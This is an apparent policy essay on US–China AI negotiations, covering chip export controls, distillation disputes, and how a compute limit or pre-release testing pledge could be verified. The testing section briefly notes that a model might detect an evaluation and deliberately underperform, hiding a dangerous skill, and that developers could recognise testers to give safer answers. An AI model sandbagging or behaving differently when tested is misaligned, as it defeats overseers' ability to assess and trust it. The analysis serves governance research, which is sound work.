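BIS has given Chinese negotiators another reason for distrust. It now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited renting computing power to Chinese companies, although its earlier advice suggested otherwise. Companies that thought they were obeying American law have learned that the US government believes they have been breaking it for three years. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether the United States might reinterpret an AI agreement in the same way.

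The complaint that Washington disguises its controls as safety measures is less convincing. The US government justified the 2022 controls mainly by citing China's military modernisation, and the November rule by citing national security. The argument that chip limits make AI safer comes from Amodei and McGuire, neither of whom was in government when he wrote. Still, a Chinese official who hears about safety from Bessent and then reads a rule from his department may not separate the two.

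The distrust also predates the talks. Kristy Loke and Graylin trace much of China's drive for self-reliance to American sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. Within weeks, Xi told leading scientists that China could not obtain, buy or beg for core technologies such as semiconductors. Looser chip rules would probably not change that view quickly, since Washington could tighten them again.

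### Copied models and suspended access

American officials and companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, which means putting a very large number of questions to a strong model and training another model on the answers. Developers often do this with their own models, but American companies forbid competitors to do it with theirs. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence against DeepSeek. McGuire lists "distillation attacks" beside chip smuggling as part of a Chinese campaign to steal American technology. The American agencies made a similar accusation in September. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of China's progress came from copying.

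The dispute makes it harder for the two countries to compare safety tests, one of the more promising subjects for the talks. Singer wants them to discuss how to organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But he would not let either side explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger. He wants American developers to help officials decide what is safe to discuss, but a company that believes a Chinese competitor has copied its model will probably want to share very little.

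The suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 reminded foreign customers that they can lose access to an American model that runs on American servers. A hospital that has downloaded a Chinese model's weights can keep using them whatever either government decides. Loke thinks China wants to be known as a reliable and fairly cheap supplier of AI, and the suspension helps it make that case. The suspension also makes Beijing less likely to agree to limits on open weights, because Chinese developers can offer open weights to customers who fear being cut off. It is not known to have changed either government's position in the official talks.

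### Do controls make Beijing more willing to talk?

If pressure over chips led China to join AI talks, Chinese interest in the talks should rise after Washington tightens export controls and fall after it loosens them. Washington has made only five major changes to the controls, so there are few cases to compare.

| American step | What China did about AI talks |
|---|---|
| First broad controls, October 2022 | Showed little interest in the Biden administration's proposals |
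| Tighter controls, October 2023 | Agreed to expert talks a month later, then used them to protest against the controls |
| H20 ban and reversal, April–July 2025 | Raised AI as an area for cooperation in October |
| H200 sales allowed, January 2026 | Agreed to a government dialogue in May and an incident channel in September |
| Limits on renting, November 2026 | Threatened countermeasures, then promised more cooperation on AI |

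China moved towards talks after both kinds of change, so the record doesn't show that either one caused the move. The 2026 agreements came when Washington had loosened the controls and mostly refrained from adding new ones. On 28 September Guo called the AI dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. McGuire writes that the Chinese government had long sought such a dialogue, but he argues that pressure would make Beijing negotiate in good faith, which is a harder claim to test.

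The events of November support a weaker version of the claim. On 17 November the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Beijing had suspended a ban on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States, and an obvious way to retaliate was to let that suspension expire later that month. Instead Xi met Trump at the airport, and the Chinese account of their meeting pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thought Xi wanted to preserve his relationship with Trump because things could get worse and China needed to stop further controls.

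On that reading, the new limits gave Beijing a reason to keep talking to Trump, but it was hoping for relief on chips, as it had in Geneva. None of the five steps led China to accept a published limit on what its developers train or release. No Chinese decision-maker has said publicly what part the controls played, and two days of diplomacy in Shenzhen provide little evidence.

### Do controls leave less computing power for safety tests?

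The evidence that export controls limit safety testing is mainly what Graylin heard in Shanghai. His contacts have an interest in looser controls, and he gives no figures for how much computing power any laboratory spends on tests. Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as compliance, so a laboratory with more chips might use them all to train a stronger model. xAI, an American company that the controls do not restrict, still got an F in the Future of Life Institute's latest index.

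The claim is more plausible for some kinds of safety work than for others. Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training it, and the November rule still lets a Chinese company rent roughly 330 advanced chips without triggering the new data-centre control. That is probably enough for many pre-release tests. Continuous monitoring of the kind OpenAI introduced in August takes more computing power, which a Chinese laboratory short of chips would find much harder to spare. Chinese engineers also spend time adapting their models to domestic chips, and some of them might otherwise spend that time on safety.

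A laboratory could support its complaint by publishing how much computing power it used for training and for safety tests before and after 19 November. A drop in both would probably be partly due to the controls, but a drop in testing alone would mean the laboratory had chosen to protect its training.

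## Verification: what each country could check

A Chinese laboratory could publish how much computing power it spends on safety tests, but Washington could not confirm the figures. Most promises the two governments might make about AI have the same problem. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as any process by which states can assess whether the others are keeping an agreement. Some checks are unilateral, such as satellite photography, and need nobody's permission. Others are cooperative, meaning a country shows evidence to its rival. Neither kind can verify a promise about intentions, such as the 2015 promise on commercial hacking, because an inspector can only observe actions.

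Some promises are much harder to verify than others. The two governments might promise that humans will take part in military decisions, that developers will test models before release, or that nobody will train a model above a certain size.

### Human involvement in military decisions

The understanding that Bessent reported from Shenzhen would be the hardest of the three to check. Outsiders can read military doctrine, watch exercises and examine the wreckage of weapons, but they could not learn from these whether a general decided to launch an operation or only approved a software recommendation.

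An inspector with access to a headquarters would learn more. The command system's records might show a recommendation at 02:14:05 and an approval four seconds later, which would suggest that the officer had barely read it. But a ten-minute gap would not prove that the officer had thought about it. The army could also remove the approval step after the inspector left. Harack and colleagues describe the same problem with weapons, since a country can change a drone's software after an inspection.

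Another option is to let inspectors confirm that a weapon's onboard AI has no access to the firing mechanism. This is technically possible, but a computer elsewhere could send the firing signal instead. The inspectors would also see design details that could help their own side defeat the weapon.

A less intrusive proposal uses cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that fix the contents of a record without revealing them. The weapon would record its actions in logs, and its owner would send the other government a code for each log. Later, perhaps after years, the owner would open the logs to neutral analysts, who could use the codes to check whether anyone had altered the logs since. The codes could not show that the logs were accurate when they were made, and the delay would make the method little use in a crisis. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable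 to a "very limited" degree today, and to a limited degree after five years of serious effort.

### Testing before release

Outsiders can see when a developer releases a model, read any test results it publishes, and ask the model their own questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why these checks are not enough. They miss models that a company uses only internally. A dishonest developer might also recognise testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them safer answers. Testing a model after release also cannot show that the developer tested it beforehand.

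An inspection could establish whether the released model is the one the developer tested. The developer's records should show which file it tested, on what date and with what result. Inspectors could then compare the digital fingerprints of the tested and released files, which would differ if even one number in the model had changed. They still would not know whether the developer had trained the model to do badly on the test, or whether the model had detected the test and performed below its ability, leaving a dangerous skill undiscovered.

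Inspectors may be able to test a model without seeing it. Some AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties combine data without showing it to each other. The developer supplies the encrypted model and the testers supply encrypted questions. Both sides first read the program that will combine them. The chip runs only that program, and a digital signature confirms where the result came from. An American institute could test a Chinese model this way without receiving its weights, and the Chinese developer could not train the model for the questions because it would not have seen them. Britain's AI Security Institute has run such a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. However, Baker and colleagues expect that attackers, who here would include American and Chinese intelligence agencies, could break the current versions.

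The tests of GLM-5.3 showed that open weights make outside testing much easier, because testers do not need the developer's permission. Chinese developers that publish weights are easier to check on this promise than OpenAI or Anthropic.

But outsiders get the weights only when the developer publishes them, which is too late to stop the release. Limiting training after that would not help much either, because someone could add a dangerous skill to the published weights with far less computing power than the original training took.

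### A limit on the largest training runs

Suppose the two countries agree to limit the training of any model to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. If a modern chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 130,000 chips would reach the limit in about three months, but 13,000 would need almost two and a half years. Anyone exceeding the limit would therefore need many chips or a long time, and governments can look for the chips.

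Computing power is only a rough measure of danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on pretraining as a stand-in because the field does not yet understand safety well enough to verify something better. Training methods also improve, so the same limit would allow more capable models each year. Bengio and colleagues report that gains increasingly come from work done after the initial training, which is how GLM-5.3 acquired its hacking skills, so the limit would have to count that later training too.

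According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors would need to answer four questions to verify such a limit. Did the developer train its declared models as it said? Did those models comply with the limit? Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work? Are there any undeclared data centres? A cheater needs to defeat only the weakest of these checks, so perfect records from known data centres are of little use if a country can hide another one.

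| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and declarations | How much computing power each side says it has | Cloud companies already hold much of the data |
| Satellite and power monitoring | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | Available now |
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Routine in nuclear safeguards, new for AI chips |
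| Security features in chips | What programs and data a chip used | On some chips, but probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | What data chips sent each other | Designs |
| Power sensors on chips | Whether activity fits the declared work | Experiments |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know and will say | Could start quickly |
| Intelligence | Potentially anything, but unreliably | Available now |

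**Chip counts and declarations.** Each government would declare its large data centres, who owns them, how many chips they contain and what the chips are used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that companies renting out computing power already record chip types, hours of use and power draw for commercial reasons. The other side could compare the declared total with sales records, which is easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's leading chips. However, smuggled chips would be missing from those records, and Beijing would have to share the records of the factories that make Huawei's chips.

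The more chips inspectors miss, the sooner a secret project could reach the limit. If a country has a million chips and inspectors can account for 950,000, a secret project could use at most 50,000 and would need nearly eight months to reach the limit. If they can account for only 800,000, the project could reach it in two months.

**Satellite and power monitoring.** If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, a cluster of 130,000 chips needs about 200 megawatts, which requires large buildings and power lines that a satellite can see. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that analysts can turn electricity use into a rough estimate of computing power. They cannot tell from electricity use whether the computers are training a model or simulating the climate. A country could also spread the work over 20 sites of 10 megawatts each, none of which would stand out. Harack and colleagues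 deliberately assume that developers will be able to split training this way with little loss of efficiency. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

**On-site inspection.** Inspectors could count chips, read serial numbers, look for undeclared cables and install seals or cameras. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for lessons in the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear technology to military uses. The comparison works better for missing chips than for chips that stay in place, because a chip used for a forbidden training run looks the same afterwards as one that was not. To detect that kind of misuse, inspectors would need a record of what the chips had done.

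**Signals from the chips.** Such a record could come from security features in the chips themselves, from taps on the cables between them, or from sensors that measure their power use. One way to use it would go as follows:

1. As the developer trains a model, the equipment regularly saves a fingerprint of the model and its data.
2. The developer declares the whole run, including how much computing power it took.
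3. Inspectors pick a few stretches of the run at random.
4. The developer puts the data, code and weights for those stretches into a neutral data centre that both countries have inspected and neither can spy on.
5. The computers there repeat the work and check that the result matches the fingerprints.

The inspectors would then add up the declared work. If a data centre was busy all month but its declared runs account for only 70 per cent of the computing it could have done, they would ask about the other 30 per cent.

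Distrust of the equipment is a serious obstacle. Nvidia and Huawei have both built or announced forms of confidential computing, but China is unlikely to rely on a feature designed by Nvidia, or the United States on one designed by Huawei. Nobody can fully check the structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in devices separate from the AI chips, which could use older and simpler chips that the two countries inspect or make together.

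These devices are at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a gateway that copies the traffic in and out of a group of chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) is more experimental, using measurements of the current flowing into Nvidia H200 chips during training, ordinary use of a model and unrelated computing, including cases where training was hidden inside work declared as ordinary use. Nobody has yet built the neutral data centre. In 2025 Harack and colleagues estimated that a crash programme could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. There is no public sign that either government has started such a programme.

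Even working devices would cover only the chips they monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a developer could do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and then use the results in a large, apparently legal run. The developer might also disguise forbidden work as permitted work.

**Whistleblowers and interviews.** A training run with 130,000 chips would need engineers, electricians and suppliers, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the simplest methods to set up, but their success depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal those people are. The United States would probably learn less this way than China, because a Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners would risk prison, while American AI employees publicly criticise their employers.

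Intelligence agencies might use spies, intercepted messages or hacking to find a data centre that every other method missed. Before 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on their own means, such as satellites, to check their nuclear arms agreements. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but they can't count computations that way, and agencies can't be sure of having a source in the right laboratory. A government that does find a violation may keep quiet, because publishing the evidence could expose the source.

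### How good detection has to be

No combination of these methods would catch every violation, but it might not have to. Suppose each country gets a payoff of 3 if both respect the training limit. A country that cheats without being noticed gets 4, since it ends up with a better model than its rival. If the rival detects the cheating and responds, for instance by abandoning the limit too, the cheat gets 2. With a detection chance of *p*, cheating is worth on average:

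4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p*

Restraint is worth 3, so it is at least as good as cheating when the chance of detection, *p*, is one half or more. If undetected cheating were worth only 3.2, cheating would be worth 3.2 − 1.2*p* on average, and a detection chance of one sixth would be enough to make restraint as good.

A limit that requires little is therefore easier to verify well enough, much as Downs and colleagues found that shallow agreements are easier to sustain. The great powers, for example, accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. They agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after negotiators had spent decades working out how to verify it.

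The response to cheating matters as much as the chance of detecting it. If a country that gets caught still ends up with a payoff of 2.8, the chance of detection has to be at least five sixths. A country caught cheating on AI could easily do that well, because if it were caught after a three-month training run, it would still have the model.

Several weak methods can add up to a fairly strong one. If each has a 20 per cent chance of catching a violation and they work independently, three together have a 49 per cent chance and four have a 59 per cent chance. But some methods would fail together. A secret data centre would have no inspectors, taps or sensors in it, so only satellites, intelligence or staff who disclose it could reveal it.

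These payoffs assume that each country mainly fears losing the race. If both are more afraid of losing control of AI, a secret training run looks worse, because it endangers the country that runs it. Suppose the run has a one in four chance of ending in a disaster worth 0. Even if nobody detects it, its average value is then 3, the same as restraint. If the chance of disaster is any higher, cheating is worth less than restraint, and verification is no longer needed to deter it.

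Verification would still be useful for reassurance. Suppose that cheating alone is now worth 2.5, that both countries get 1.5 if they both race, and that a country gets 1 if it holds back while its rival races. A country that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same, since it gets 3 when both hold back, but one that expects its rival to race should race too, since 1.5 is better than 1. With these numbers, each should hold back only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the other will. Two governments that distrust each other could therefore still race, and inspections could prevent that by showing each that the other had stopped.

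This works only if both governments are frightened. McGuire thinks Beijing worries more about falling behind. If he is right, China's calculation is closer to the original one, with its detection chance of one half.

### Transparency and secrecy

An inspector who confirms that a data centre has kept to the limit may also learn how the developer trains its models or where an army keeps its computers. Closer inspection makes cheating easier to detect, but it can also reveal more sensitive information. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services against him.

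American companies already accuse Chinese developers of copying their models, so they would hardly welcome Chinese inspectors near their model weights. Beijing worries that Washington could use a full count of China's chips to find the suppliers of any that arrived in breach of American export controls. Chinese officials would be tempted to leave out those chips, which would also be the easiest to use for a secret training run. Kimmel says China is reluctant to offer the openness that arms control depends on, and that it seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it is behind.

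Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, among others, have doubted that AI verification is politically feasible. Harack and colleagues reply that such work did not consider tools, such as confidential computing, that let a country prove something without revealing its secrets. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that these tools could make AI rules credible while protecting state and company secrets.

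That is plausible for commercial data centres, but the tools need much harder testing. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which experts play a country trying to evade the checks, and a year later Baker and colleagues still listed such tests as an unmet need. Neither government has much reason to trust a system with its most valuable models until skilled attackers have tried and failed to break it.

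Governments can reduce the conflict in simpler ways. They could agree to show inspectors sensitive records only after a delay, when the secrets are worth less, although inspectors would also discover violations later. Harack and colleagues also advise states not to put AI data centres beside secret military equipment. This would cost little for unbuilt data centres and make later inspections easier to accept.

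### Agreements that need little checking

Some useful agreements need little verification. If Washington warns Beijing that a stray AI agent has entered Chinese systems, the victim can check its own records the same day. A false warning would gain the sender little, and the victim may well discover an unreported intrusion anyway.

A country that receives a test method can also largely check it by running it. If American testers send a Chinese laboratory a better test of whether a model helps with nerve agents, the laboratory can see for itself whether the test works. Harack and colleagues say states could already verify agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, as long as the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. Kimmel wants a working group to begin with this sort of information sharing, which requires little of either country, and move towards closer cooperation later.

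The case against unverified promises is that they give false comfort. A government that believes its rival is testing dangerous models for safety may spend less on its own defences, and leaders who have signed an agreement can claim to have dealt with the problem. The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union joined and then secretly violated for years by running an enormous biological weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors who might have found it. Information sharing can also mislead if a government reports minor incidents and withholds serious ones.

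This objection is strong against a promise that leads the other side to give something up. A country that respects a training limit goes without a more powerful model because it believes its rival is doing the same, and it falls behind if that belief is wrong. The objection is much weaker against warnings and shared tests. A hospital in Chengdu should protect its servers whether or not the incident channel works, and a laboratory that receives a poor test can keep using its own.

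The two governments therefore have good reason to start exchanging warnings and test methods now, but not to accept a training limit before they have tried out the checks. They could try the checks first at one commercial data centre in each country. Its owner would declare a month's work, and the other country's engineers would use jointly inspected sensors to look for a training run that the owner had hidden as a test. If the engineers failed to find it, both governments would learn, before accepting any limit, that the sensors were not good enough.
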